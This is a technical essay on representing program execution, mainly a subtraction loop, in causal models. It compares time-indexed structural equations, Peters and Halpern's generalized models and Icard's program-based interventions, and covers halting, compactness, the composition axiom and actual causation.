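Even without a time map, the equation for R is not computable. It has to give R some value when no flag is ever 1. We can use the special value "undefined", which Ibeling and Icard suggest for the position of a 77th aircraft when there are fewer than 77. Suppose a machine computes R from the states and flags. If every flag is 0, it must halt and output "undefined" after reading only finitely many flags. If we then change an unread flag to 1, the machine still outputs "undefined", although R is now a number. Using any fixed number in place of "undefined" leads to the same problem.

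Although the subtraction program halts on all positive inputs, an intervention can make it run forever. Setting B_1 to 0 on input (12,8) does this. Holding a fixed at 5 when b starts at 12 does too, because b then settles at 2 and never equals a.

R still cannot be assigned a time even if the model allows only finitely many interventions in a run, each setting a or b to a positive number. For every step there is a later one at which an intervention could change a. The restriction does make every altered run halt, because a + b falls with each iteration after the last intervention, so a machine can compute R by waiting for the first flag that is 1.

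### Three ways to represent the result

One option is to allow a stage after all the finite steps. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) uses a more general condition than a time map. It requires only a well-order, an ordering in which every non-empty set of variables has a first member. The natural numbers followed by one extra item are well-ordered, so R can come after every A_t, B_t and H_t. The solution is still unique, because if there were two, the equation for the first variable on which they differed would have the same inputs in both and so give the same value. The paper also assumes that each variable has finitely many values, but this argument does not need that.

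The equation for R is still not computable, because computing it for arbitrary programs would solve the halting problem. It therefore falls outside the paper's subclass of computable models. R also depends on infinitely many variables, whereas *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* requires well-founded dependence and finitely many parents for each variable. These two conditions hold exactly when we can order the variables, consistent with the direction of influence, so that each has only finitely many before it. The list A_0, B_0, H_0, A_1, B_1, H_1 and so on has this property, but R can't be added to it because infinitely many variables would have to come before R.

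Another option is an equation that sometimes has no value. Ibeling and Icard's general definition permits this, though their computable class does not, and they briefly discuss models that "crash" under some interventions. A machine for R would read the flags in order until it found a 1, and would run forever if there were none. R would still have to come after all the finite steps. The larger drawback is that a solution must satisfy every equation, so when R has no value the whole model has no solution. After B_1 is set to 0 on (12,8), for example, the model no longer gives the correct answer that A_3 is 4. The statements that R would be 4 and that R would not be 4 also both become false, because Ibeling and Icard count a what-if statement as true only if there is a solution.

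We can also give up the single variable R and use a variable O_t for "the program has returned by step t":

O_0 = H_0  
O_{t+1} = 1 if O_t = 1 or H_{t+1} = 1, and otherwise 0

For each step t, another variable can hold the returned value, or "none" if the program hasn't returned yet. Each of these variables has a finite time index and a computable equation, so the model stays in the computable class.

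Researchers in program semantics define loops in a similar way. *Loop unrolling* (2025) defines a loop as an infinite union of sets of executions, where the set L_i contains those that finish in fewer than i iterations. L_0 is empty, and L_1 contains the executions in which the exit condition holds at the start. O_t is 1 exactly when the run belongs to L_{t+1}. *Denotational Semantics for Probabilistic and Concurrent Programs* (2025) defines the meaning of a while-loop as the limit of a chain that starts from "no value" and unrolls the loop once more at each stage. In both cases the loop is the limit, whereas the causal model has a variable for each stage of the approximation but none for the limit.

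| Representation | Fits a time map | Solution if the run never ends | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R after all finite steps | No | One, with R "undefined" | Not computable |
| R with a partial equation | No | None | Computable where they have a value |
| O_t for every t | Yes | One, with every O_t equal to 0 | Computable |

### Halting as an infinite disjunction

In terms of the variables O_t, "the program halts" means "O_0 is 1, or O_1 is 1, or O_2 is 1, and so on". This disjunction has infinitely many parts, but formulas in Ibeling and Icard's logic are finite. The basic formulas are conditionals such as "if A_1 were 6, O_4 would be 1". Each sets finitely many variables and describes finitely many others, and we can combine finitely many of these conditionals with "and", "or" and "not".

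In general, no finite formula can replace the disjunction. In a computable model, a machine can compute any variable's value by first computing the earlier variables that its equation reads. The times decrease at each stage, so this process ends, and the machine can therefore evaluate any finite formula. Suppose one formula were true in exactly those step-indexed models in which some O_t is 1. We could then decide whether any program halts on any input by building its model and evaluating the formula, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. The subtraction program alone does have such a formula, because it halts exactly when both inputs are 0 or neither is. That formula depends on a fact about subtraction and would be wrong for other programs.

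Halpern and Peters (2022), in *Reasoning about Causal Models with Infinitely Many Variables*, reach a similar limit for models defined by their possible outcomes instead of by equations. Two models have the same binary variables X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on. The first allows every assignment with finitely many 0s, and the second allows every assignment with finitely many 1s. In both models, any finite group of variables can take every combination of values, so the same finite formulas are true in both. If we interpret the variables as halting flags, every run of the first model halts, but the second includes a run that never halts, in which every flag is 0.

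This limitation is related to compactness. A logic is compact if every set of formulas that cannot all be true together has a finite subset whose formulas cannot all be true together. If we added the formula "the program halts" to the language, we could combine it with "O_0 is 0", "O_1 is 0", "O_2 is 0" and so on. These cannot all be true, but any finite number of them can, since the program might halt after the last step mentioned.

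Ibeling and Icard prove that their logic is not compact even without such a formula. For every i, they take the formula "if X_{i+1} were 1, X_i would be 1, and if X_{i+1} were 0, X_i would be 0". Any finite number of these can be true together, because we can give the highest-numbered variable time 0 and count up to X_0. All of them together would require times that decrease forever, which is impossible. These formulas describe the same chain that has two solutions when there is no time map. So the time map, which guarantees a unique solution, also makes the logic non-compact. The logic therefore has no system of finite proofs that covers every consequence of an infinite set of assumptions, and Ibeling and Icard's axioms are complete only for finite sets. This matters here because a full description of a loop's steps is an infinite set.

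An earlier paper, *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018), studies programs that may run forever and puts halting into the meaning of the conditionals. One kind of conditional in its language is true only if the altered program has a run that halts with the stated result, so a single formula can express halting. As a result, no program can decide in general whether such a conditional is true. The logic is not compact either, but the proof is different. Let f be an uncomputable function with f(n) ≠ n for every n, and consider the infinite set of formulas stating that every variable starts at 0 and that, for each n, setting X_n to 1 makes X_{f(n)} and no other variable become 1. A program with a look-up table can satisfy any finite subset of these formulas, but a program that satisfied all of them would compute f.

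### Steps after the program has halted

The program on (12,8) halts at step 2, but the model also has variables for step 5. Suppose somebody sets A_5 to 6. With the equations given at the start, the model computes H_5 afresh from the current values. It finds that 6 and 4 differ, sets the flag to 0, and the loop starts again. A latched flag stays at 1 once it has been 1:

H_{t+1} = 1 if H_t = 1 or A_{t+1} = B_{t+1}, and otherwise 0

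With this equation the flag remains 1, and the later steps copy the state (6,4) forward without subtracting anything.

| Step | No intervention | A_5 set to 6, recomputed flag | A_5 set to 6, latched flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4,4) | (4,4) | (4,4) |
| 5 | (4,4) | (6,4) | (6,4) |
| 6 | (4,4) | (2,4) | (6,4) |
| 7 | (4,4) | (2,2) | (6,4) |

Without interventions, the two models agree on every input. They also agree if an intervention sets A_2 to 6, since this happens before the test that would have ended the run. In both models the program then goes through (6,4) and (2,4) and returns 2. The models differ only under interventions on later steps or on the flags.

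Both models could correctly describe a device. A circuit that compares two registers continuously will start subtracting again if somebody changes one of them, so it matches the recomputed flag. A processor that has left the loop will not, although the changed number may stay in memory, so it matches the latched flag. The choice can also change the result. If the result is defined as the value of a at the first step with flag 1, it is 4 in both models. If it is defined as the value at which a settles, it is 2 with the recomputed flag and 6 with the latched one.

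The program text supports neither model, because the program has no state at step 5 on this input. We could represent this by giving A_t and B_t the value "none" at every step after the run halts. Setting A_5 to 6 would then assign a number after the program has halted, and the next state would still be "none". This convention keeps the equations computable and the solution unique, but it adds a rule for an event that the program does not define.

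We could also forbid the intervention. Halpern and Peters give each model a set of allowed interventions, and their language has no formulas about the others. But that set is the same for all inputs, and step 5 exists only on some. On (6,1) the program reaches its final state, (1,1), after exactly five iterations, so setting A_5 there is an ordinary one-time setting. If we forbid it because of (12,8), we also forbid it on (6,1). To treat the two inputs differently, a model would have to specify, for each input and each intervention, which outcomes follow, if any.

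## Models that list the outcome of each intervention

A generalized structural equations model specifies, without equations, which outcomes follow from each input and intervention. Peters and Halpern, who introduced it, point out that an ordinary structural equation model already works like a function that takes a context (the input) and an intervention and returns the solutions of the altered equations. They keep this function but don't require its values to come from equations.

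### The definition and the reasons for it

Formally, the model is a pair (S, F). The signature S consists of:

- a set of exogenous variables and a set of endogenous variables
- a non-empty range of possible values for each variable
- a set I of allowed interventions, each of which gives values to some of the endogenous variables (the empty intervention gives values to none)

All of these sets may be infinite. F takes an allowed intervention and a context and returns a set of outcomes, where an outcome is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables. The set may contain one outcome, many or none. The only condition on F is that if the intervention sets X to x, then X equals x in every outcome.

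These models have no equations to replace, so a second intervention on an altered model needs its own definition. Peters and Halpern combine the two interventions, using the later value for any variable that both set, and look up the outcomes of the combined intervention. They prove that on ordinary models this gives the same results as replacing equations twice.

Peters and Halpern give up equations mainly because of continuous time, in which endless chains of dependence like X_i = X_{i+1} are unavoidable. A modeller could avoid these chains by calculating the state only at multiples of a small time step, as numerical software does. Peters and Halpern object that the modeller would then have to design and defend new approximate equations for every system, choose a step size that suits both the system and the question, and check that the choice did not affect the results.

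Programs run in discrete steps, so they avoid this problem, but the format is still useful for loops because it can include a result variable and represent runs that never end.

### The subtraction program as a table

Let the context be the pair of inputs, and let the endogenous variables be R and, for every t from 0 upwards, A_t and B_t. The value "none" marks a step that the run does not reach. To find F, we run the program with the intervention in place and write down what happens. These are a few of its infinitely many rows:

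| Input | Intervention | States | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12,8) | none | (12,8), (4,8), (4,4) | 4 |
| (12,8) | A_1 set to 6 | (12,8), (6,8), (6,2), (4,2), (2,2) | 2 |
| (12,8) | B_1 set to 0 | (12,8), (4,0), (4,0), and so on forever | undefined |
| (12,8) | a held fixed at 5 | (5,8), (5,3), (5,3), and so on forever | undefined |
| (12,8) | A_5 set to 2 | (12,8), (4,8), (4,4), then "none" except that A_5 is 2 | 4 |
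| (6,1) | A_5 set to 2 | (6,1), (5,1), (4,1), (3,1), (2,1), (2,1), (1,1) | 1 |

The last two rows have the same intervention, which comes after the program has returned on (12,8) but not on (6,1). The result variable, which could not be included in a model with a time map, is now an ordinary column. The definition does not require F to be computable, so it allows this column even though no algorithm can fill it in for every program.

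There are other ways to record a run that never halts. Peters and Halpern face a similar choice with differential equations that have no solution beyond some moment. Their procedure returns "No solution", which makes the set of outcomes empty. They also describe an alternative that keeps the values up to the point of failure and records "error" from then on.

Listing the endless sequence of states in the third row, with R given the value "undefined", is more accurate than entering an empty set or "error". An empty set would omit correct values, such as 4 for A_3. It would also make every what-if statement about the intervention true, because in this framework "if B_1 were 0, R would be 7" is true when R is 7 in all outcomes, and there would be no outcomes. The entry "error" suits a run that breaks down, for example by dividing by zero, but each step of this run has a definite state.

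### Leaving out interventions

Peters and Halpern use a shell game to show why the set I matters even when there are only a few variables. Suzy turns over one of two shells, and the house then turns over the other. She wins a dollar if she chose shell 1. The variables S_1 and S_2 record whether each shell has been turned over, and Z records her winnings. The only allowed interventions are setting S_1 to 1 and setting S_2 to 1. Both lead to S_1 = S_2 = 1, but Z is 1 after the first and 0 after the second, so no equation that computes Z from S_1 and S_2 can give both results.

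An ordinary model can represent the game if it has an extra variable for Suzy's choice. Peters and Halpern acknowledge this but call the variable redundant, because the intervention already records her choice. Many modellers would add it anyway, since her choice decides the winnings. The example therefore proves only that the new format is more expressive for a given set of variables.

For the subtraction program, allowing only finite combinations of one-time settings to positive numbers removes the non-halting rows. But I is the same for all inputs, so no choice of I removes the fifth row and keeps the sixth. A modeller who wants to keep the sixth row has to decide what F returns for the fifth.

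### Which axioms still hold

Halpern had earlier given a system of axioms for ordinary structural equation models. Halpern and Peters work out which of them survive without equations. Besides the general laws of logic, the axioms make these demands:

| Axiom | Demand | Status without equations |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | No variable has two values in one outcome | Always holds |
| Definiteness | Every variable has a value from its range | Always holds |
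| Effectiveness | A variable set to x equals x | Always holds |
| Composition | Setting a variable to a value it has in some outcome leaves that outcome possible | Holds in "coherent" models |
| Recursiveness | Influence never runs in a circle | Holds, in a stronger form, in acyclic models |
| Existence and uniqueness | Every intervention has at least one outcome, and at most one | Two separate conditions |
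| Reversibility | Two settings that lead to each other are already possible together | Has no counterpart with infinitely many variables |

When there are finitely many variables with finite ranges, the three axioms that always hold, together with the laws of logic, are complete, meaning they can prove every formula that is true in all generalized models. Coherence, acyclicity, existence and uniqueness are independent of one another. Adding the axioms for any of these properties gives a complete system for the models that have them.

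When a variable has an infinite range, the definiteness axiom cannot be written as a finite formula, because it would have to list every value, as in "A_1 is 0, or A_1 is 1, or A_1 is 2, and so on." Halpern and Peters replace the axiom with a rule of inference that checks only the values mentioned in the formulas and one unmentioned value, which stands for all the rest. The rule works because the formulas can express only that a variable equals a value. If they could also express that A_1 is greater than 2, the unmentioned values 0 and 5 would no longer be interchangeable, and the rule would allow false conclusions. Halpern and Peters expect they could extend the rule to comparisons but do not do so.

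Without the composition axiom, a table can list a different outcome when an intervention sets a variable to the value it already has. For example, on (12,8), A_1 and R are both 4 when nobody intervenes, but a row could give R as 7 when A_1 is set to 4. The subtraction table satisfies the axiom because we filled it in by running the program, and setting a variable to the value it already has does not change the run.

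Acyclicity needs a new definition, since no equations show which variables depend on which. Halpern and Peters call a model acyclic if, in each context, the variables can be ordered so that changing the value an intervention gives to X never changes the possible joint values of the variables before X. One of their examples, with binary variables A, B and C, shows why the definition must use joint values. A and B are equal when C is 0 and differ when C is 1, but each can be 0 or 1 in both cases. Changing the value C is set to therefore changes which pairs of values A and B can take, but not which values each can take separately.

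The subtraction table is acyclic under the order A_0, B_0, A_1, B_1 and so on, with R after all of them. It would not be acyclic if we had entered non-halting runs as empty sets. Setting B_1 to 0 on (12,8) would then leave no outcomes, and so no possible values for A_0, while setting B_1 to 8 would leave A_0 at 12, so an intervention after the first iteration would seem to change the input. No other ordering would help, because an empty set of outcomes differs from a non-empty one whichever variables we look at. For differential equations, Peters and Halpern report that the version with "error" values satisfies a form of acyclicity.

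An acyclic generalized model can still have several outcomes for one intervention. For example, the chain X_i = X_{i+1} is acyclic in this sense if the variables are put in reverse order, but it has two outcomes.

The reversibility axiom explains an earlier failure. No equations for the values at which a and b settle could be right both when someone holds a variable fixed and when nobody intervenes. A table with just a and b as endogenous variables can be right in every case. On (12,8) its rows include:

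- no intervention: (4,4)
- a held fixed at 3: (3,2)
- a held fixed at 1: (1,1)
- b held fixed at 1: (1,1)

Holding a at 1 brings b to 1, and holding b at 1 brings a to 1. Reversibility then requires (1,1) to be an outcome when nobody intervenes, but the only outcome without intervention is (4,4). Every ordinary structural equation model satisfies reversibility, so none can match this table, even when we make it finite by limiting the inputs and held values to 12.

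Conversely, Peters and Halpern prove that a finite generalized model is equivalent to an ordinary one if it satisfies all of Halpern's axioms and allows every intervention. To get the equation for X, they set all the other variables to each combination of values and read off the value of X. The equivalence can fail if some interventions are missing. For example, the shell game satisfies every axiom but has no equivalent ordinary model with the same variables.

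### Systems that switch when a condition holds

In *A Unifying Framework for Causal Modeling with Infinitely Many Variables* (2025), Peters and Halpern list existing frameworks that their format covers, including structural dynamical causal models (which describe change in continuous time), causal constraints models, counterfactual resimulation and the usual causal reading of hybrid automata. Their format covers a framework if a table can give the same outcomes, which is easy to satisfy because almost any function counts as a table. The causal constraints models of *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, for example, are exactly as expressive as generalized models. To translate a table into constraints, we write one constraint for each intervention. The constraint applies when someone sets the variables in that intervention, and it permits only the outcomes in the matching row of the table.

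Hybrid automata describe systems that change both smoothly and suddenly. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (2000) defines one as a graph whose points are control modes and whose arrows are switches between modes. Each mode has conditions on its starting values, on the values allowed while it lasts and on how fast they change. Each switch has a condition that determines when it can happen and how it changes the values. Peters and Halpern adapt Henzinger's thermostat example. The temperature starts at 20 degrees with the heater off and falls by 0.1 per unit of time. The heater may come on below 19 degrees and must come on before the temperature drops below 18. Once on, it adds 0.5 per unit of time, may go off above 21 degrees and must go off by 22. Because the heater can switch at different times, one intervention has many outcomes. The generalized model has two variables for each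 moment, one for the temperature and one for the mode.

The subtraction loop is also a hybrid automaton if we add a clock. In the mode "running", a and b stay constant while the clock rises from 0 to 1. The automaton must then subtract the smaller number from the larger and reset the clock or, if the numbers are equal, switch to the mode "stopped". On (12,8) it stops at time 3. If somebody sets a to 6 at time 1.5, it passes through (6,2), (4,2) and (2,2) and stops at time 5. The values of a and b determine when the mode changes, just as they determine when the while-loop ends.

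Counterfactual resimulation comes from molecular biology. *Counterfactual Resimulation for Causal Analysis of Rule-Based Models* (Laurent, Yang and Fontana, 2018) studies simulations in which molecules react according to rules, such as "if this enzyme is bound to a molecule that lacks a phosphate group, attach one". Each rule comes due at random times. When it does, the simulation checks the rule's condition and, if it holds, changes the mixture. To find out what would have happened without some event, the method blocks that event and reruns the simulation with the same random schedule. Suppose binding is due at time 1 and the attachment of the phosphate at time 2. If we block the binding, the condition fails at time 2 and no phosphate attaches. Laurent and colleagues say that the binding enabled the attachment, because it was the last event to create a state that the attachment needed. One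 event prevents another if it was the last to create a state that rules the other out. Each event missing from the rerun can be traced back to the blocked event through a chain of enabling and preventing.

In Peters and Halpern's version, the schedule is the context, and the allowed interventions set only blocking variables, one for each rule, group of molecules and moment. In the subtraction program, a blocked iteration leaves a and b as they were, and the next iteration makes the same subtraction instead. Blocking any finite number of iterations on (12,8) therefore delays the result but leaves it at 4. If the table listed only these interventions, we would think that the state after one iteration made no difference to the result, although changing a from 4 to 6 at that point makes the program return 2.

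### Outcomes without mechanisms

One objection is that a table records what would happen without representing how each step brings about the next. The row for A_1 = 6 ends with R = 2, but nothing in the model connects (6,8) to (6,2). Peters and Halpern partly accept this objection. Their models have no causal graphs, so they lack the graphical methods that researchers use to derive the effects of interventions. But they say the format captures systems that equations cannot, and shows how much causal reasoning is possible without graphs.

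They also argue that many causal concepts depend only on the interface, meaning the pairing of contexts and interventions with outcomes. Their chief example is actual causation, the question of what caused a particular event in a particular case. They adapt a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl. In an outcome v, X = x is an actual cause of an event E if:

1. X = x and E both hold in v.
2. Some allowed intervention gives X a different value, possibly while keeping some other variables at their values in v, and E is false in at least one of its outcomes.
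3. If X consists of several variables, no smaller selection of them meets the first two conditions.

This definition does not mention equations, so it applies to tables unchanged. On (12,8), A_1 = 4 is an actual cause of R = 4, because setting A_1 to 6 makes R equal 2. The 2025 paper states that responsibility, blame and explanation carry over for the same reason. Peters and Halpern defined actual cause for their models in their 2021 paper, although *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) claims that they never did.

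Whether A_1 = 4 is an actual cause depends on I. If I leaves out all changes to A_1, then A_1 = 4 is not an actual cause of anything, even though the device is the same. Peters and Halpern point out that the third condition also fails in some continuous systems. Suppose the thermostat's heater stays off until time 20, when the temperature reaches 18. Turning it on for any short interval would have made the temperature higher. But every interval contains a shorter one that would also have raised the temperature, so no interval is minimal and none is a cause. The heater being off at a single instant does count as a cause, because one outcome of switching it on at that instant is that it stays on for a while. If I excludes changes at single instants, the heater's state causes nothing. Peters and Halpern leave a better definition for infinitely many variables as an open problem.

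Even the single-instant solution meets the second condition only because of the words "at least one". In another outcome, the heater goes off again immediately and the temperature at time 20 is still 18. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) is stricter and requires that changing a cause could have prevented the effect on every branch of the computation, so the single instant would not qualify.

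The same paper keeps the equations and gives each a delay of one step. Such a model could represent the subtraction loop with one equation for a and one for b, each computing the variable's next value from the current values of both. *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* likewise treats equations as mechanisms that turn the changing values of exogenous variables into changing values of endogenous variables.

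How much a table omits depends on which interventions it includes. If we can set A_1 and B_1 to any pair of numbers, the rows for A_2 and B_2 show everything the loop body does at that step. We can then recover the equation for each step, much as in the proof for finite models. But if the only interventions change A_0 and B_0, the table fits both a circuit that keeps comparing its registers after the numbers are equal and a processor that has left the loop. We can ignore this difference when asking how the input affects the output, but not when asking whether a table could ever support an implementation claim.

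Peters and Halpern's treatment of differential equations shows why knowledge of the separate mechanisms is still necessary. If two quantities each change at a rate equal to the other's current value, and somebody holds the first at 0 for a period, their initial rule for F lets the second take any values during that period, because the rule applies the differential equations only while nobody is intervening on either quantity. They judge this useless for modelling and adopt a stronger rule, which keeps the second quantity's equation in force while the first is held. Both rules give a function F that satisfies the definition of a generalized model. The reason to prefer the stronger rule is that interfering with one mechanism should leave the others working, and the definition does not include that requirement.

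## Programs treated as causal models

A program's text determines what happens after someone interferes with a run, because the unchanged instructions keep running. If someone changes `a` after the subtraction program's first iteration, the same test and two subtractions produce the rest of the run. A modeller can therefore use the program itself as the causal model, without equations or a table of outcomes, and define an intervention as a change to how the program runs.

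An early proposal of this kind came from psychology. Chater and Oaksford (2013), in *Programs as causal models*, argue that programs have a causal structure that supports counterfactuals, which can reveal the nature of mental representations. They also suggest that programs serve as causal models of the outside world in perception, thought and language. In 2017 Icard gave the idea an exact definition.

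### Blocking a program's writes

Icard's programs are Turing machines with a tape reserved for variables X_0, X_1, X_2 and so on, each holding a natural number. Each variable has its own infinite sequence of squares, where the number n is written as n ones followed by zeros. Only finitely many variables are nonzero at the start.

An intervention chooses some variables and a value for each. It takes the program's code and returns the code of a new program, in two steps:

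1. It adds instructions at the beginning that write the chosen values.
2. Before every original instruction, it adds a routine that checks whether the square under the head belongs to a chosen variable. If it does not, the instruction runs as before. If it does, the machine runs a copy of the instruction that leaves the square unchanged but is otherwise the same.

The chosen variables thus keep their values throughout the run, and every instruction that reads them gets those values. To hold a at 3 in the subtraction program, we write 3 to a and ignore all later writes to it, which amounts to running this program:

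```
a := 3
while a ≠ b:
    if a > b:  do nothing
    else:      b := b − a
return a
```

The effect of an intervention depends on which variables the instructions read. Suppose another version of the program copies a and b into c and d, does all its subtractions on c and d, returns c, and writes each new value back to a and b only for display. Without interventions, a and b go through the same values as before. But if somebody holds a at 3 on the input (3,2), the original program never halts, while this version still returns 1. The two versions therefore count as different causal models.

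### Holding a variable fixed and setting it once

On the input (3,2), the program normally returns 1 after two iterations. The table compares this run with two kinds of intervention:

| Iterations so far | No intervention | a held at 3 | a set to 3 once, after the first iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,2) | (3,2) | (3,2) |
| 1 | (1,2) | (3,2) | (1,2), which becomes (3,2) |
| 2 | (1,1), returns 1 | (3,2) | (1,2) |
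| 3 | | (3,2), and so on forever | (1,1), returns 1 |

If we hold a at 3, the loop halts only if b starts at a positive multiple of 3. From 12, b goes through 9 and 6 to 3, and the program returns 3. When b is 2, the program keeps subtracting 2 from 3 but cannot store the result in a, so the loop never ends.

Setting a variable once changes the program's current state but not the program itself. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, similarly distinguish interventions on a system's states from interventions on its dynamics, the relationships that determine how one state leads to the next. In one example, a treatment at time 10 cuts the volume of a growing tumour by 60 per cent. The tumour then grows along its original curve, 10 time units late, and reaches the same final volume. Setting a back to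 3 likewise makes the program repeat its original run one iteration late. Holding a fixed changes the dynamics, because it removes one of the loop's two subtractions.

The tumour returns to its old equilibrium, but setting a variable once can also have a lasting effect. Changing `a` from 4 to 6 after the first iteration on the input (12, 8) changes the result from 4 to 2, because the program can stop at any pair of equal numbers and the new state leads to a different pair.

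Holding a variable fixed can also change which equations describe the settled values. Weinberger, in *Intervening and Letting Go*, discusses a gas whose surroundings keep its temperature constant. In a sealed container of fixed size, the temperature and volume determine the pressure. Under a movable piston with a weight on top, the temperature and pressure determine the volume. Weinberger argues that neither model is better, because each is correct for one physical arrangement, and a model of how the gas changes over time yields both. In the subtraction program, the starting value of a affects where b settles if a is free to change, but not if an intervention holds a at a chosen value. Equations for the settled values could not cover both cases, but the program does.

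Icard's definition allows only holding fixed. To express a one-time setting, we have to write the program so that each value gets its own variable, as in his race between the tortoise and the hare:

```
t := 0
while A[t] ≠ B[t]:
    if A[t] > B[t]:  A[t+1] := A[t] − B[t];  B[t+1] := B[t]
    else:            A[t+1] := A[t];  B[t+1] := B[t] − A[t]
    t := t + 1
return A[t]
```

Holding A[1] at 3 on (3,2) now gives the last column of the table. The program text has a fixed length, but the tape has as many variables as any run could need. In this version, setting A[5] to 2 on (12,8) still gives 4, because the program halts when t is 2 and never reads A[5]. With the step-indexed equations, determining this result required an extra assumption about steps after halting.

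### What-if statements about runs that never halt

Ibeling and Icard turn this definition into a theory of conditionals in their 2018 paper on simulation models. Each model consists of a Turing machine and its initial tape. The variables are binary, though Ibeling and Icard note that the same logic covers variables with more values. The formula [α]β stands for "if α were true, β would be true", where α lists some variables and the values at which to hold them. It is true if β holds at the end of every halting run of the program with those variables held fixed. A deterministic program has only one run on each input, so [α]β is true if that run either ends with β true or never ends.

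This makes some strange statements true. If somebody held a at 3 on the input (3,2), the program would never halt. The statements "if somebody held a at 3, the result would be 17" and "if somebody held a at 3, the result would not be 17" are both vacuously true, because there would be no halting run to serve as a counterexample.

The paper also defines a dual operator, written ⟨α⟩β, as "not [α] not-β". It is true if at least one halting run of the altered program ends with β true. For a deterministic program, this means that the run halts and β is true at the end. On the input (3,2), the two operators compare as follows:

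| Intervention | Statement about the result | [α]β | ⟨α⟩β |
|---|---|---|---|
| a held at 1 | It is 1 | True | True |
| a held at 1 | It is 17 | False | False |
| a held at 3 | It is 17 | True | False |
| a held at 3 | It is not 17 | True | False |

The dual operator is closer to the ordinary meaning of "the result would be 17", because it requires the program to produce a result. Icard (2017) reads conditionals this way, and Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, takes ⟨α⟩β as the basic form. One of Ibeling's examples is a program that checks whether X_0 is 1 and, if so, writes 1 to X_1. From an empty tape it halts with both variables at 0, but ⟨X_0⟩(X_0 and X_1) is true, because holding X_0 at 1 makes the program write 1 to X_1. With no intervention in the brackets, ⟨⟩β means the unaltered program halts with β true.

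Each operator can be defined from the other, so the language can express the same things whichever one we take as basic. But both operators describe only the tape at the end of a run. If we hold a at 3 on (3,2), the run never halts and b stays at 2 forever. Neither operator can express this, since [α](b = 2) is true only vacuously and ⟨α⟩(b = 2) is false. We can get around this by adding a variable N to the program and making the loop stop after at most N iterations. Holding a at 3 and N at 5 then gives a run that halts with b equal to 2. Like the variable O_t in the step-indexed model, N replaces one question about an endless run with a separate question about each finite stage.

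When a program can have several possible next steps, no formula in the language can express that every possible run halts. Suppose that, under some intervention, one of two possible runs ends with β true and the other never ends. Then [α]β and ⟨α⟩β are both true, because both formulas concern only runs that halt.

### Why composition fails

The composition axiom, also called cautious monotonicity, lets us infer "if A and B were true, C would be true" from "if A were true, B and C would both be true". In Icard's counterexample, Alf's neighbours Bea and Cam would each like to help him if he were in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other is already helping. When they learn that he is in trouble, each checks whether the other is there. If not, each prepares to help and then goes, without checking again. In the program, A means that Alf is in trouble, B and C mean that Bea and Cam go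 to help, and D and E mean that Bea and Cam intend to help. All five variables start at 0.

```
if A = 1 and C = 0:  D := 1
if A = 1 and B = 0:  E := 1
B := D
C := E
```

| Line | A held at 1 | A and B both held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| 2 | E becomes 1 | E stays 0, because B is 1 |
| 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

So if Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would both go, but if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would not go. Composition rules out this combination.

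Composition always holds in an ordinary structural equation model. Suppose that setting A to 1 gives a solution in which B and C are also 1. If we then replace the equation for B with B = 1, the same assignment still satisfies every equation, so C is still 1. This argument doesn't carry over to programs, because a program's variable can have several values during a run. Suppose that when we hold A at 1, B becomes 1 only at the end of the run. If we hold B at 1 as well, it is already 1 when the program reads it to compute C, so C can end with a different value.

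A loop can violate composition in the same way. Suppose we add a variable n to the subtraction program to count the iterations. On (12,8), the run ends with a = 4 and n = 2. If we hold a at its final value of 4 from the start, the program does only one subtraction, from (4,8) to (4,4), so n ends at 1.

Without the counter, the subtraction program obeys composition for interventions on a and b if we require runs to halt. Every halting run from positive numbers ends with both variables equal to some d that divides every starting value we have not overridden. If we also hold one of them at d, repeated subtraction still brings the other to d. Under the weaker operator [α]β, composition fails even for this program. On (3,2), holding a at 3 gives an endless run, so the claims that b would end at 3 and that the result would be 17 are both vacuously true. Composition then implies that the result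 would be 17 if a and b were both held at 3, but the program would return 3 at once.

An obvious reply is that the neighbours example hides a difference in time. Let B_0 record whether Bea is going when Cam looks, and let B_1 record whether she goes in the end. If Alf were in trouble, B_1 and C_1 would be 1. Composition then implies only that C_1 would still be 1 if we also set B_1 to 1, which is true. The statement that Cam would stay at home is about setting B_0 to 1, but B_0 would be 0 if only Alf's trouble were given. The same reply applies to the counter example, because holding a at 4 means setting A_0 to 4 when it is actually 12.

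Ibeling and Icard accept that time indices remove the counterexample, but they consider it too strict to require them everywhere. They point out that researchers often leave time out of causal models, and that we may not know the internal order of a program's steps. For example, an image-generating program might draw clouds and a blue sky when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. We can still ask which conditionals are true of such a program without knowing how it works.

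The image example is weaker than the neighbours example, because the request for a blue sky and the blue sky in the picture are naturally two different variables. Putting "blue sky" in the request does not fix the picture's sky while the program draws. Still, their answer is reasonable if the aim is to describe how people use conditionals, or what an opaque program does. Icard himself says that structural equation models may often be more useful for causal explanation in science. Time indices seem unavoidable if the aim is to say that a device went through certain states in a certain order, because the order is then part of the claim.

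A similar failure occurs in neural networks as well as Turing machines. Ibeling and Icard credit Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors with finding this in 1991. Balkenius and Gärdenfors studied conditionals about neural networks, where clamping a node resembles intervening on a program, and found that some core principles of this kind of reasoning failed.

### How a program can detect an intervention

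A program can test whether somebody is holding one of its variables fixed by changing the variable and reading it back. For a binary variable X, the test looks like this:

```
old := X
X := 1 − X
if X = old:  held := 1
else:        held := 0
X := old
```

If there is no intervention on X, the second line changes X, held becomes 0, and the last line restores X. If an intervention fixes X, the second line can't change it, so X still equals old and held becomes 1. The program can then behave differently than it would without the intervention. The test works only if no intervention also fixes old or held.

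We can put such a test at the start of the subtraction program:

```
old := a
a := a + 1
if a = old:  return 17
a := old
```

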